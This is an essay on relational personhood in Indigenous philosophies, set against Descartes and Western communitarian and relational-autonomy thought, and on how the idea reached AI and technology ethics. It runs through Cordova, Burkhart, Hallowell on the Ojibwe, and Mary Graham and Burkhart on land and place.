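# Relational Personhood and Obligation in Indigenous Philosophy, and Their Use in the Ethics of Technology

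## Background: the Cartesian individual, the word "Indigenous" and three meanings of "person"

Relational personhood is the view that relationships make someone a person, rather than being added to a person who already exists. Many Indigenous peoples hold some version of it. The relationships are with kin and community, and often also with animals, rivers, stones and a particular stretch of land. Belonging to a family or a place already brings duties to it. Since about 2018, Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers have brought these ideas into the ethics of technology, especially debates about artificial intelligence, and other writers have followed them.

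Many of these authors contrast their view with a European one, which they trace to René Descartes. The Cartesian individual is the self pictured as a thinking thing, complete and certain of itself apart from body, place and other people. Critics blame Descartes's account for a great deal, so it helps to know what he actually argued.

### Descartes's argument

In *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes decides to treat as false anything he can doubt in the least, to see whether any belief remains. He first rejects the evidence of his senses, because they sometimes deceive, and then mathematical proofs, because people make mistakes even in simple geometry. Finally, he rejects everything else that has ever entered his mind, because we can have the same thoughts while asleep, when none of them is true.

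Descartes then notices that he must exist to think that everything is false. He states this as "I think, therefore I am" and takes it as the first principle of his philosophy.

Having shown only that he exists, Descartes then asks what he is, and this is the step that matters for relational personhood. He finds that he can suppose he has no body, and that there is no world and no place for him to be in, but he cannot suppose that he does not exist. If he had merely stopped thinking, however, he would have had no reason to believe that he existed, even if everything he had ever imagined were real. He concludes that he is a substance whose whole nature is to think, and which "has need of no place, nor is dependent on any material thing". Without the body, the mind would still be all that it is. He gives no separate argument about other people. He supposes them away with the rest of the world,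 and he does not need them in order to know what he is.

Descartes's ability to doubt that he has a body does not show that he could exist without one, because the doubt reflects the state of his knowledge. In the same way, someone can be certain that a masked man is standing in front of him and doubt that his father is, even if the masked man is his father.

In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes appeals to God's power to argue from what he can conceive to what is true. He holds that God can make anything that he clearly and distinctly conceives, exactly as he conceives it. If he can clearly conceive one thing apart from another, God could make the two exist apart, so they really are two things. He has a clear idea of himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and a clear idea of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He concludes that he is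 distinct from his body and can exist without it.

The argument now depends on whether that idea of himself is complete. Descartes says it is because he observes nothing else that necessarily belongs to his nature. But as the theologian Antoine Arnauld pointed out to him at the time, failing to observe that something belongs to one's nature is different from seeing that it does not. A defender of relational personhood can likewise argue that kin and land may be part of what Descartes is, and that introspection may be a poor way to discover this.

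Descartes himself also described a less isolated self than the stock Cartesian individual. In the same *Meditations*, he denies that he sits in his body like a pilot in a ship. A pilot sees a hole in the hull, whereas Descartes feels pain when something hurts him, and he infers that mind and body make up "a certain unity". In the *Discourse* he also holds that no imperfect being could last a single moment without God, but he gives no comparable role to a place or a family.

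### What outlived the dualism

Few philosophers still believe in a thinking substance without a body, but the idea of a solitary thinker has lasted better. In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, Lynne Baker finds a self-enclosed self in Roderick Chisholm's theory of knowledge, which starts from what is directly evident to the mind, and in Jerry Fodor's account of mental content that does not depend on the outside world. She also finds it in Galen Strawson's work, even though he is a materialist.

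Baker herself rejects it, and she moves a long way towards a relational view while staying within the Western tradition. She argues that thinking of oneself as oneself requires a concept of oneself, which is useless without ordinary concepts, such as "toy" or "shark", to apply to oneself and others. Ordinary concepts need a public language, because if a castaway invented the word "shark" for himself, nothing could make his use of it wrong. Having a public language requires other people who can correct one's mistakes, so on her view nobody could be a person alone in the world.

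The doubtful step in Baker's argument is the one about language, which she qualifies with "at least for beings like us". This is weaker than the necessity she claims in her conclusion. Even if the argument fully succeeds, any community that uses language would satisfy it. Indigenous accounts of relational personhood typically make the stronger claim that a person is who she is because of her particular relatives and land.

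In ethics and technology, the Cartesian individual survives as the rational user, a single bounded decision-maker whose interests are settled before any relationship begins and who can answer for herself alone. This picture doesn't require a belief in immaterial souls, and much of it comes from later sources, since Locke and Kant did more than Descartes for rights and autonomy. A website shows one person a notice and asks for one click. European data protection law gives rights to a "data subject", meaning an identifiable living human being. A recommendation system treats a user's clicks as evidence of preferences she already had. The picture fits some cases badly even on its own terms. For example, a person who agrees to a genetic test discloses something about her siblings, even though nobody has asked for their consent.

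Kat Wehrheim's *Neighbourly Networks* (2024) finds the same inheritance in international law. Wehrheim, a non-Indigenous philosopher in Britain, discusses Iñupiaq whalers in Alaska, for whom whales and people are kin. The community communicates with a whale partly by drumming before the whale gives itself, and drums again at the celebration afterwards. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples protects religious practice in one article and subsistence in another. A state can therefore cap the hunt according to nutritional need, permit the dancing as religion, and comply with both articles while dividing a single practice. Wehrheim probably overstates the role of nutrition in the quotas, since the whalers have long argued for theirs on cultural grounds as well, but the point about the two articles does not depend on this.

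### Three questions inside the word "person"

The question "What is a person?" is about the nature of a certain kind of thing. In the early sixth century, Boethius answered that a person is an individual substance of a rational nature. Descartes's idea of a thinking thing is related to that answer, and relational personhood is a rival account to both.

A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, so that others can owe it something. Almost everyone agrees that a newborn baby has moral standing, though it does not reason, and many people would say the same of a dog without calling the dog a person.

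In law, a person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, and so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, under a 2017 statute. A legislature can grant this status and later remove it without any change in the nature of the thing.

Arguments about personhood go wrong when they confuse one question with another. Someone may hear that a river is a legal person and take this for a claim that rivers think, or hear that a people regards stones as relatives and take this for a claim about the stones' legal status. The confusion can also be tacit. Wehrheim observes that when a discussion assumes that personhood depends on being human, or on capacities modelled on human ones, it leaves out, without anyone noticing, the view that a person is a possible partner in a relationship, of whatever species.

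Separating the three questions helps avoid confusion when comparing views, but it is not neutral, because many relational accounts deny that the questions have separate answers. If the relationship that makes me a person also places me under a duty, nobody can settle what I am before asking what I owe. The legal question may not be separate either. Leroy Little Bear writes in *Jagged Worldviews Colliding* (2000) that in Aboriginal societies the philosophy, values and customs are also the law.

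### Whom "Indigenous" covers

The United Nations has never adopted a formal definition of "Indigenous". Its bodies mostly use a description by José Martínez Cobo, who reported to it in the 1980s on discrimination against Indigenous populations. He described Indigenous peoples as those who have a historical continuity with the societies that lived on their territories before invasion or colonisation, regard themselves as distinct from the societies that now prevail there, and are not dominant within them. The International Labour Organization's 1989 convention makes a people's self-identification a fundamental criterion. In this usage, the word covers the Cree, the Lakota, the Māori, the Sámi of northern Europe, the Ainu of Japan and Aboriginal Australians, among thousands of others. The UN estimates that there are over 470 million Indigenous people in about 90 countries.

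Ubuntu, a southern African ethic according to which one becomes a person through other persons, is a borderline case of Indigenous philosophy. Most of the peoples who hold it are majorities in their own countries, and the UN's description of Indigenous peoples fits their San neighbours better. Writers on technology still often group ubuntu with Indigenous philosophies because it is also a relational account of the person that European philosophy long ignored.

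No single philosophy could belong to all these peoples, and not only because there are so many of them. The Cherokee philosopher Brian Burkhart uses the term "locality" for the way being, knowing and valuing are rooted in a particular land. If he is right, philosophies that grow out of different lands will differ in content, and Wehrheim accordingly calls their diversity necessary. The American Philosophical Association's *APA Studies on Native American and Indigenous Philosophy* (2024) shows how specialists handle this diversity. The journal invites work on the philosophers of "all global indigenous nations", and its editor introduces contributors by nation: a Métis author writing on Métis kinship, a Sámi author writing on what people owe to rocks.

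Authors still speak of a family of views, partly because they find real resemblances and partly because a conversation with outsiders needs a starting point. The best-known attempt to state these resemblances is by Little Bear, a Blackfoot scholar of the Kainai nation. He led a group of Indigenous academics who began a ten-year series of conferences, now called the Dialogues, with physicists such as David Bohm. Wehrheim, drawing on a 2008 thesis by Glenn Parry, reports three elements that Little Bear put forward there.

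On the first view, the universe is alive and imbued with spirit. Little Bear argues that if everything is animate, everything has spirit and knowledge, so all things are like me, and "then all are my relations". Like Descartes, he reasons outwards from himself, but he concludes that he is surrounded by relatives, whereas Descartes found himself alone. The step from likeness to kinship assumes that kinship consists in likeness of spirit, which a critic could deny. Little Bear also supports the view by saying that Aboriginal languages do not divide the animate from the inanimate. This is doubtful as a claim about grammar, since linguists sort Blackfoot and Cree nouns into those two classes, but it is more plausible as a description of how speakers regard what they talk about.

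On the second view, human beings take part in a creation that is still going on and that has patterns rather than laws. In Little Bear's account of the Plains peoples, creation continues only if someone renews it. People do their share of this work by holding ceremonies such as the Sundance, retelling the creation stories and singing the songs again.

The third is harder to put into English. Alongside the manifest, which is the physical world, there is what is manifesting, or coming into being, and this is spiritual. Knowledge limited to the manifest misses half of what there is. Little Bear hints at this when he writes that, in the education a child traditionally receives, the boundary between waking and "the reality in dreamtime is almost nonexistent". Descartes similarly noticed that nothing in a thought itself marks it as a waking one, and he treated this as a reason to distrust waking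 experience. For Little Bear, the closeness of waking and dreaming lets a child learn from both.

Wehrheim adds that the division into three was only ever meant to explain the view to outsiders, and that his later work treats the elements as inseparable. Little Bear says in his own essay that he is describing the Plains Indians, and that North American philosophies are similar enough for the concepts to apply generally. He does not extend the claim to the Sámi or the Māori, so anyone who does needs evidence from those peoples. Later writers often forget this, and critics who accuse such lists of homogenising can fairly point to it.

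### How the ideas reached AI ethics

- **2017:** Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, publishes "Resisting Reduction: A Manifesto" in the *Journal of Design and Science*.
- **2018:** Jason Edward Lewis (Hawaiian and Samoan), Noelani Arista (Kanaka Maoli, that is, Native Hawaiian), Archer Pechawis (Cree) and Suzanne Kite (Oglala Lakota) answer Ito in the same journal with "Making Kin with the Machines".
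- **2019:** The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group holds two workshops in Honolulu, in March and May.
- **2020:** The group publishes the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*, with Lewis as editor.
- **2023:** Abundant Intelligences, an international research programme under Lewis and the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga, begins work.

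## How relationships make a person

In the opening essay of *American Indian Thought* (2004), edited by Anne Waters, the Standing Rock Sioux scholar Vine Deloria Jr. reports a belief among tribal peoples that people are "the sum total of their relationships". Relatives prayed for a child before its birth so that it would have a family to be born into. Many tribes punished the worst crimes with banishment, which meant that they stopped recognising the offender's humanity. *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), a reply to Joi Ito by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista and colleagues, draws on Deloria's work.

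Deloria reports the belief but hardly argues for it. Two other contributors to the collection offer arguments. Viola Cordova's is about how people learn to behave, and Brian Burkhart's is about how they come to know things.

### Cordova's "We" and "I"

Cordova, who was Jicarilla Apache and Hispanic, was one of the first American Indians to earn a doctorate in philosophy in the United States. In "Ethics: The We and the I", she begins by observing that a creature living entirely alone would not need ethics, because it would have nobody to adjust its behaviour to. Our ethics therefore depends on how we understand people who live together, and she thinks societies have started from two different understandings.

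She argues that the West starts from the "I", an individual who could in principle live by his own rules. Her chief example is Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who pictured individuals competing for scarce goods. If people are like that, group life has to be justified. Its rules come from outside the individual, and others enforce them with threats and rewards. She thinks Christianity works the same way, since the believer treats his neighbour well to please a god who will reward him.

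Other peoples, including Native Americans, start from the "We". In this view, human beings are social from the start and want to remain in their group. A newborn still has to learn how to be a human being among these particular people ("He has never been here before," as Cordova often heard people say). The main lesson is that one's actions have consequences for others, and adults teach it largely by giving the child choices. When Cordova's father caught her and her siblings jumping on a brass bed, he showed them the sharp metal angles and the small joints that held the frame together, and explained what would happen if it collapsed. He then remade the bed and left the room without forbidding them to jump. The children found another game. Years later, her son broke a garage window with a basketball as the family was leaving for pizza, and he announced, without being told to, that his share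 of the pizza would pay for the glass.

Cordova contrasts the two outlooks by imagining a driver at a red light at four in the morning, with no one around. If the law is only external to him, he can drive through without a qualm. If he has made the rule part of his character, he stops, and he would feel guilt and shame if he did not. In a Native society, she says, such feelings prompt a person to repair the damage, and once he has done so he has no reason to keep feeling them.

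The difference between these drivers is real, but it doesn't match the difference between "I" and "We" as neatly as Cordova suggests. Immanuel Kant put the individual will at the centre of ethics, yet he also insisted that we give ourselves the moral law and that acting for a reward has no moral worth. The tribes that Deloria describes, though We-societies, banished people, which is a clearly external sanction.

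The two starting points still differ in which question they need to answer. Someone who begins with the "I" has to explain why he should care about anybody else, which European moral philosophers have spent centuries trying to do. Caring needs no special explanation for someone who begins with the "We", who has to explain instead how a member of the family could come to act as though he were not one.

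Cordova finds a similar starting point in Aristotle, who said that a man alone was either a god or a beast, and who thought that we become honest by practising honesty. Unlike the Greeks, she includes mountains, water, air, plants and animals in the "We", all as equals, because in her view everything that exists belongs to a single process. In support of this ethic, she points out that Native societies lasted for tens of thousands of years. That shows that people can live by such an ethic, but not that the societies lasted because of it. She also concedes that the Aztecs and Incas seem to have had slaves.

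### Burkhart's reversal of Descartes

Brian Burkhart's "What Coyote and Thales Can Teach Us" is an essay about knowledge. In many American Indian stories, Coyote wonders so hard about how things work that he forgets his relatives and gets into trouble. Thales, the early Greek philosopher, fell into a well while studying the sky. Plato told that story to show what a philosopher is like, whereas people tell the Coyote stories to show how not to behave. Burkhart draws from the Coyote stories what he calls the principle of relatedness, that the most important things to keep in mind are those around us, to which we are most directly related.

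Burkhart then criticizes Descartes's idea that knowledge belongs only to individuals, each of whom acquires it for himself. He thinks this is a deeper bias than the split between mind and body, which philosophers usually name as the great Cartesian mistake. He answers "I think, therefore I am" with a principle he attributes to Native philosophy, "We are, therefore I am."

Burkhart's argument for this formula is mostly about evidence. If "I" comes first, as it does for Descartes, my experiences count for more than yours, because I have them and only hear about yours. With "We" first, that difference matters about as much as the one between what the hand feels and what the foot feels. Anyone who wants to understand something must then take account of what other people have seen, including the dead, whose experience is passed down in stories.

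In his Seneca example, three sisters (corn, beans and squash) offered to feed the people if they planted the three together and kept up certain ceremonies. Planting them this way also kept the soil supplied with nitrogen, and it fed the Senecas for centuries. One farmer alone probably could not have discovered this.

The "therefore" in Burkhart's "We are, therefore I am" is best read as explanatory, meaning that I am who I am because of us. Burkhart is not looking for a certainty on which to build, as Descartes was. The formula would be a poor replacement for Descartes's proof, since Descartes had found that he could doubt other people but not himself. The inference is also trivial, because I am one of us. Burkhart tells of a Native storyteller who explained that the earth rests on the back of a turtle. When a listener asked what held up the turtle, the storyteller said that there must be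 turtles all the way down. In Burkhart's view, the listener wrongly assumed that a belief needs something underneath it.

Burkhart says that in Native philosophy there are no real contradictions, because the general picture is never finished and an odd experience has no completed theory to contradict. This is a good reason not to dismiss what someone reports seeing. But it doesn't settle the harder question of what the "We" should do when its members' experiences conflict and they still have to act, as when farmers disagree about when to plant but must choose a day.

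### Persons who are not human

The best-known evidence for how wide the "We" can be comes from Irving Hallowell, an American anthropologist who did fieldwork in the 1930s among the Ojibwe (or Anishinaabe) of the Berens River in Canada. He introduced the phrase "other-than-human persons" for some of the beings they dealt with. *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960) starts with the word "grandfather", which the Ojibwe used for old men and also for the sun and the beings in their sacred stories. Human and other-than-human grandfathers both gave blessings and could impose a taboo in return. An anthropologist would have assigned the human grandfathers to the study of family and the others to the study of religion, but the Ojibwe made no such division.

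Like Blackfoot and Cree, Ojibwe has two classes of noun, which Europeans labelled animate and inanimate, and the word for "stone" is in the animate class. Hallowell once asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and said, "No! But some are." Hallowell concluded that the grammar leaves open the possibility that a stone is alive but does not amount to a theory about stones. People judge from experience whether a particular stone has shown signs of life.

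The same man had seen a big round stone roll along behind his father during the Midewiwin, a ceremony of the Ojibwe medicine society, but the Ojibwe attributed the movement to his father's power, not to the stone's own will. In another case, a white trader dug up a boulder and suggested that it must belong to the pavilion of a ceremonial leader named John Duck. Duck bent down and asked the boulder whether it had ever been there, and he reported that it said no. Hallowell infers that Duck was treating this stone as a person, but declines to infer that the Ojibwe think of stones in general as persons.

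Later writers have read the old man's answer more relationally. Fritz Detwiler, in *Native American Philosophy and Unified Knowledge*, takes it to mean that stones become animate to the man when he enters a relationship with them. Detwiler also mistakenly attributes the answer to a Lakota elder. Graham Harvey, in *If Not all Stones Are Alive…* (2017), proposes that a being of any species becomes a person by behaving as a person should, according to the manners and ethics of the place. The answer is only four words long and fits both readings, but Hallowell's plainer reading has better support because the old man's own example was a stone he had seen move.

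Archer Pechawis, who is Cree and co-wrote *Making Kin with the Machines*, says he speaks only for himself. He reports that in Plains Cree certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them and animate while the play lasts. This illustrates the relational idea, since only what someone is doing with the toy has changed. He adds that a record player is animate and a radio is not, which is hard to explain by anyone's relationship with either. The two classes evidently don't separate persons from things, and Pechawis doesn't claim that they do. He says that neither class is better than the other, and that everything in both has a place in wahkohtowin, the Cree and Métis concept of kinship and the duties it carries.

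In *The Dance of Person and Place* (2010), the Shawnee philosopher Thomas Norton-Smith names an "expansive" concept of persons as one of four themes common to American Indian philosophies. On this concept, not only humans but also animals, plants, ancestors and places can be persons, and their part in a network of social and moral relationships is what makes them persons. According to the summary in the P2P Foundation's *Relatedness and Circularity as the Key World-Ordering Processes*, humans become persons only if they take moral responsibility for nature and for the relationships they discover in it.

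Norton-Smith relies on Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher who held that there can be many right versions of the world, and no ready-made world behind them that we could use to decide which is best. Goodman's view protects the expansive concept of persons from a biologist who says that bears aren't persons. It also weakens the concept, because if the bear is a person in one version and not in the other, the biologist has made no mistake, and nobody has given him a reason to treat bears differently.

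A tradition can recognize many kinds of persons without holding that relationships make them persons. The Ojibwe view of the person, as Hallowell describes it, is closer to Descartes's than to Deloria's. In his account, all Ojibwe persons, human or not, have an inner vital part that endures and an outward form that can change. Memory, will and speech belong to the inner part, which can leave the body during sleep, so a sorcerer's body may lie in his wigwam while he is abroad as a bear.

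Cordova offers one possible reply. In "Approaches to Native American Philosophy", another essay in the Waters collection, she warns that "soul", a word Hallowell uses freely, very likely has no counterpart in a culture other than one's own. The warning is fair, but Hallowell's account of the vital part doesn't depend on that word. The Ojibwe he knew needed other persons for a different reason, to reach the goal of life they called *pimadaziwin*, a long and healthy life free from misfortune. Nobody could reach it without help from both human and other-than-human persons.

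### How strong is the claim?

When someone says that relationships make a person, they could mean any of these:

- Dependence: I would not exist without others.
- Description: nobody can say fully who I am without mentioning them.
- Constitution: I am nothing apart from them.

Philosophers call a relation constitutive of a thing if the thing would not be what it is without that relation. The claim that my relationships constitute me therefore means that I would not be who I am without them, which is a stronger claim than that they affect me.

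The dependence claim is obviously true, and Descartes could have accepted it without changing his philosophy. It doesn't show that relationships constitute a person. A loaf depends on a baker for its existence, but it is still a loaf after the baker leaves. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1970 that a person could not have had different parents, which would make one kind of dependence necessary. But that would make only two relatives indispensable, and the person may never have met them. Kripke also argued that a wooden table could not have come from a different block of wood, and nobody concludes from this that tables are relational beings.

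The description claim is true of everything if we take it strictly. A full description of a stone would include its distance from Winnipeg, even though that distance makes no difference to the stone. The claim becomes interesting when we restrict it to descriptions that matter, such as "daughter", "aunt" or "Apache". Even the restricted claim doesn't show that relationships constitute a person. A woman needs a niece or nephew to be an aunt, but she still exists if her only niece or nephew dies. To get from description to constitution, we have to add that these descriptions capture what I most basically am.

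"Person" might itself be such a description. A piece of carved wood is a bishop in chess only because of the board, the rules and the other pieces. If "person" works in the same way, then without any relationships there would still be a living human body, but no person. This status reading of the constitution claim is much easier to defend than the literal reading, on which nothing would be left.

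The authors need different strengths of the claim, and some of them need less than they say:

- Cordova's theory of conduct needs only dependence, together with the fact that people want to stay in their group. Waters, in introducing her essay, says something stronger: "without the group there is no self". Cordova's own remarks fit the status reading. She calls the newborn "merely humanoid" until the group gives him an identity, and says that a child usually received human status at a naming ceremony at about eight or nine.
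- Burkhart's theory of evidence needs only the claim that my experience has no priority just because it is mine. His images suggest constitution, though. Aristotle had argued that a hand cut off from the body is a hand in name only, and Burkhart's hand and foot invite the same thought. He also compares the people to an ear of corn and individuals to its kernels, an image he credits to the Tewa scholar Gregory Cajete. This one works less well for him, since a kernel keeps perfectly well by itself and is what one plants to get another ear.
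- Harvey and Norton-Smith need the status reading, because they hold that a being becomes a person by taking part in the right relationships.
- Hallowell's account of the Ojibwe needs only that nobody can live well without others.

Taken strictly, Deloria's phrase about the sum total of relationships supports the literal reading. But then anyone who gained a cousin would become a different person, because the sum would have changed. Banishment fits the status reading better. A tribe that banished a man stopped recognising his humanity, but it still took him to exist, since it was sending him away.

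The status reading has its own problem, because it allows a being to lack personhood. Andrew Frederick Smith, in *An Ecological Conception of Personhood*, accepts that no being is born a person and that a person can cease to be one. This is alarming if only persons matter. A defender could separate moral standing from personhood, so that we have obligations to an abandoned baby whether or not anyone recognises it as a person, but this gives up some of the unity that attracted people to relational accounts. Cordova's wide "We" suggests a different answer. If it includes water, air and earth, then nobody is ever outside every relationship, and neither the baby nor a hermit is the counterexample that it seems.

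### Do relations need separate things first?

Two people must exist before they can be friends, so it seems that relationships cannot make the people in them.

This is a serious objection to the literal reading, that a person is nothing but relationships. It does little to weaken the status reading, because the something that stands in the relationships doesn't already have to be a person, just as the piece of wood doesn't already have to be a chess bishop. In Cordova's account, that something is at first the newborn.

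The objection also assumes that related things always exist before their relations, but some don't. An older child becomes a sibling only when the younger is born. If you cut a bar magnet in half to isolate its north pole, you get two shorter magnets, each with a north and a south pole. Things can come into being together with the relations between them, though this leaves open whether persons do. Deloria thinks physics has already settled the matter, because quantum theory has made the idea of the solitary individual obsolete. Philosophers of physics do argue about whether particles are individuals, but nothing about human kinship follows from the answer.

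The objector can also ask who made the first person, if it takes persons to make one. Any particular child is born into a group of persons that already exists. As for how the first such group arose, language offers a parallel. Children learn to speak from speakers, but there need not have been a first speaker with speechless parents, because speech could have developed gradually out of something simpler. Personhood could have developed in the same way.

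The objection also has a moral side, which I think is more troubling for the view. If I am only a kernel on an ear of corn, it is unclear who could complain when the group treats me badly. Cordova would deny that her "We" absorbs the individual. She says that in a society of equals no one may order anyone else around, and that depending too much on others is a fault because it creates a hierarchy. In her sense, a person is autonomous when he acts on his own initiative, sees what others need, and does what he can for himself.

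### Is the Cartesian individual a straw man?

Many Western philosophers also reject the self-contained individual. In 1982 the communitarian Michael Sandel criticized what he called the "unencumbered self" in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Charles Taylor, another communitarian, argued that one can be a self only among other selves. The feminist philosopher Annette Baier wrote that "persons essentially are second persons", because each of us learned to be a person from the people who looked after us. In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar published a collection on relational autonomy, the view that a person's capacity to govern her own life depends on her relationships. Together with Lynne Baker's argument from language, this work can make the Cartesian individual look like an idea that philosophers stopped defending some time ago.

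The charge is accurate for some of its targets. Deloria complains that from Locke to Rawls the important decisions fall to individuals with "neither father nor mother, village nor tribe". Sandel had made much the same criticism more than twenty years earlier. Rawls, who imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they are, had replied that this was a device for keeping out bias and not a theory of what people are. Cordova also makes sweeping remarks about "the West", such as that its hero tends to be the lone figure who stands against the group.

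Still, most of these authors do not claim that every European philosopher is a Cartesian. Cordova counts the Greeks as partial allies. Burkhart uses "Western philosophy" to mean the mainstream that leads to modern analytic philosophy, and he finds "camaraderie" with phenomenology, the tradition founded by Edmund Husserl that studies experience as we live it. Jarrad Reddekop, in *Thinking Across Worlds* (2014), finds relational thinking in Friedrich Nietzsche and Martin Heidegger, but argues that Indigenous thought takes it much further.

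Reddekop also gives a better description of what the critics oppose. He argues that a view of the world as made up of separate units persists as common sense in how people own land, treat nature and think about freedom. Even if philosophers refute the Cartesian individual, websites will still ask each user to consent individually.

The straw-man objection, put as "Sandel already said so," can also lead people to describe a Native idea as a less developed form of a Western one. The Indigenous scholar Ashley Lance, in *Indigenous Thoughts and Ancient Philosophy* (2025), takes up Cordova's warning that people who say "this is like that" about Native and Western ideas easily make this mistake. It is more useful to ask where the accounts differ.

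These accounts differ most obviously in who can help make a person. Sandel's communities and Baier's carers are human. A communitarian might be willing to include mountains, but Taylor's and Baker's arguments for the social self depend on conversation, and neither thinks that mountains converse, so including them would require a new argument. The Ojibwe whom Hallowell met did not limit conversation to humans. During one thunderstorm, an old man asked his wife whether she had heard what was said, and she replied that she hadn't caught it.

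They also differ over autonomy. Theorists of relational autonomy mostly keep self-government as the ideal and ask which relationships help or hinder it. Cordova makes attention to other people's needs part of the ideal itself. She describes a Native student who is failing a class and never asks his white teacher for help. He thinks a decent person who could see him failing would already have offered, and that having to ask would diminish him. The teacher presumably has a different but also coherent idea of autonomy, in which a self-governing student would raise his hand.

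The feminist theorists have gone further in examining how the relationships that form a person can also harm her. They consider a woman whose family raised her to defer and who sincerely says she wants to. Cordova insists on equality within the "We", which gives such a woman grounds for complaint, but her essay does not examine a case in which the group itself teaches a member to expect less.

Finally, on a communitarian view, a community can usually move, and a church or a nation in exile may keep its members' identities largely intact. Cordova, by contrast, thinks of a "We" as a people together with its own place, and writes that the "I-society" has no homeland. Burkhart later made this tie between a people and its place, which he calls locality, the centre of his philosophy. On his view, people who lose their land lose part of what they are.

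## Why place is part of the person

Suppose a government moves a whole village a thousand kilometres, and every marriage, friendship and public office stays intact. Cordova and Burkhart, like many Aboriginal Australian thinkers, would say that the villagers have lost part of who they are. These thinkers therefore need to explain what land contributes to a person that other people cannot.

### What land adds to community

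Mary Graham, a Kombumerri and Wakka Wakka philosopher from Queensland, gives one of the clearest explanations. Her 1999 essay on the philosophy underlying Aboriginal worldviews sets out two axioms: the land is the law, and you are not alone in the world.

Under the first axiom, people learn the basic rules of life from the land, rather than making the rules themselves and then applying them to it. Graham holds that the relationship between people and land comes first, and that relationships among people always depend on it. By looking after land, people get used to caring for something outside themselves that will outlast them, and this becomes the pattern for how they treat one another. The relocated villagers would still have each other, but they would have lost the relationship with their land on which their relationships with each other were modelled.

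Graham's second axiom differs from what any communitarian might accept because her kinship system extends into the land. Each clan has its own Dreaming, an account of how ancestral beings made its part of the world and what they require of the people there. Graham says that someone who behaves like an isolated consciousness becomes a mere observer of the world, which fairly describes Descartes when he supposes that the world does not exist.

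Part of Graham's case is the psychological claim that people learn to care by looking after land, which is open to doubt. People also learn to care by looking after babies, and farmers devoted to their land have often fought their neighbours. The idea that the law is in the land also limits what a community can do by agreement. If the community were the only source of its rules, its members could agree to drain a wetland or drive out a minority without breaking any. But elders still have to say what the law in the land requires, and they can be wrong.

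The word for land in this sense is Country, usually capitalised and without "the". According to the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies, a national research body, Aboriginal people often use it for "the lands, waterways and seas to which they are connected", and the term also contains ideas about law, custom, language, spiritual belief, livelihood, family and identity. The Dulabed Malanbarra Yidinji Aboriginal Corporation, which speaks for a people of northern Queensland, says that "Country is who we are and who we belong to." The Palyku writer Ambelin Kwaymullina goes further, writing that "Country is self." People sing to Country, worry about it and long for it, and they say that it hears and takes notice.

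### Thought that floats free

Vine Deloria Jr. made place a philosophical issue in the United States with *God Is Red* (1973), a book about Native religion. He argued that Western European thought is organised around time and American Indian thought around space. Christians base their faith on events whose message they believe is for everyone. In his account, revelation for tribal peoples was "a continuous process of adjustment to the natural surrounding". A river or plateau was sacred in itself, whereas a Holy Land matters mainly because of what once happened there. This contrast is too neat, since Jews still pray towards Jerusalem, and the Ghost Dance, a new Native religious movement, spread from the Northern Paiute in Nevada to the Lakota on the Plains in 1889 and 1890. But Deloria identified a real difference in what people lose when they have to leave their land.

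Burkhart, who counts Deloria as his mentor, develops the contrast in *Indigenizing Philosophy through the Land*, an essay for Political Theology. He starts with the Secwepemc leader George Manuel, who wrote in 1974 that settlers and Indigenous peoples had been fighting for four centuries over two ideas of land. In one, land is an object that people can buy, mortgage or surrender, and people are separate from it. In the other, land is the basis of kinship, and people are part of it.

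One defence of the second idea is biological. Patty Krawec, an Anishinaabe writer from Lac Seul First Nation, says that calling the land her ancestor is "a scientific statement", because minerals from the ground pass through her food into her body. Burkhart thinks this defence is not enough, because a land speculator can agree that his body came from the soil, as Adam's did, and go on speculating. He argues that if kinship between human beings is more than a chain of causes, kinship with land must be more than that too. This shows that minerals alone cannot make land a relative, but not that land has whatever else kinship requires. A sceptic who thinks kinship requires affection or memory will need a further argument.

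Burkhart is more persuasive in arguing that people who detach their thinking from land stop noticing that their ideas came from a particular place, and mistake the customs of one region for truths about every region. In the 1630s John Winthrop, the governor of Massachusetts, argued that Indians had no title to their land because "they inclose noe Land" and kept no tame cattle to improve it. Native people in New England did farm, but not in the English manner, so Winthrop was treating an English custom as a condition for owning land anywhere. Burkhart finds the same mistake in Locke.

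People who think this way also lose what others knew about the place they have come to. The Dakota called a lake in what is now North Dakota Mni Wakan, or sacred water, and settlers called it Devil's Lake. The change may have begun as a mistranslation, but Burkhart's argument fits a mistake about as well as it fits malice. Sinclair, a settler writing about Native philosophies of naming, argues in *Righting Names* that old names hold information about what lives in a place and how to restore it. She cites the Miami word *Sikaakwa*, "skunk place" or "onion field", for the Chicago River. It's an odd example of a lost name, since "Chicago" comes from that very word, but hardly anyone who says "Chicago" now thinks of what it meant.

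A universalist can reply that a rule's local origin doesn't make it false elsewhere, any more than algebra's does. On this view, Winthrop's rule was wrong because it was self-serving, and a better universal rule, such as that people own the land they work, would have protected the Indians he dispossessed. Burkhart would presumably answer that someone still has to decide what counts as work, and that Winthrop's generation decided it based on how people farmed in Suffolk.

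### Locality and place-thought

Burkhart uses "locality" for being tied to a particular place and "delocality" for the habit of universalising. Bladow (2023), in a *Book Review* of the book that shares the essay's main title, explains that there are always multiple localities. Burkhart works mostly from those of the Lakota, the Cherokee and the Diné (Navajo), and he grew up on the Navajo Nation. He holds that even *mitakuye oyasin*, a Lakota phrase usually translated as "all my relations", has meaning only in connection with a physical land base.

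I think Burkhart can consistently claim that being and knowing are always rooted in some particular land, although this looks self-defeating because the claim itself would hold in all places. His essay title "Locality Is a Metaphysical Fact" even presents locality as a general truth. But "every place has its own weather" is also true everywhere, and you can't use it to forecast the weather anywhere. Similarly, the general claim about locality implies that there is something to learn in each place, but what that is depends on the place.

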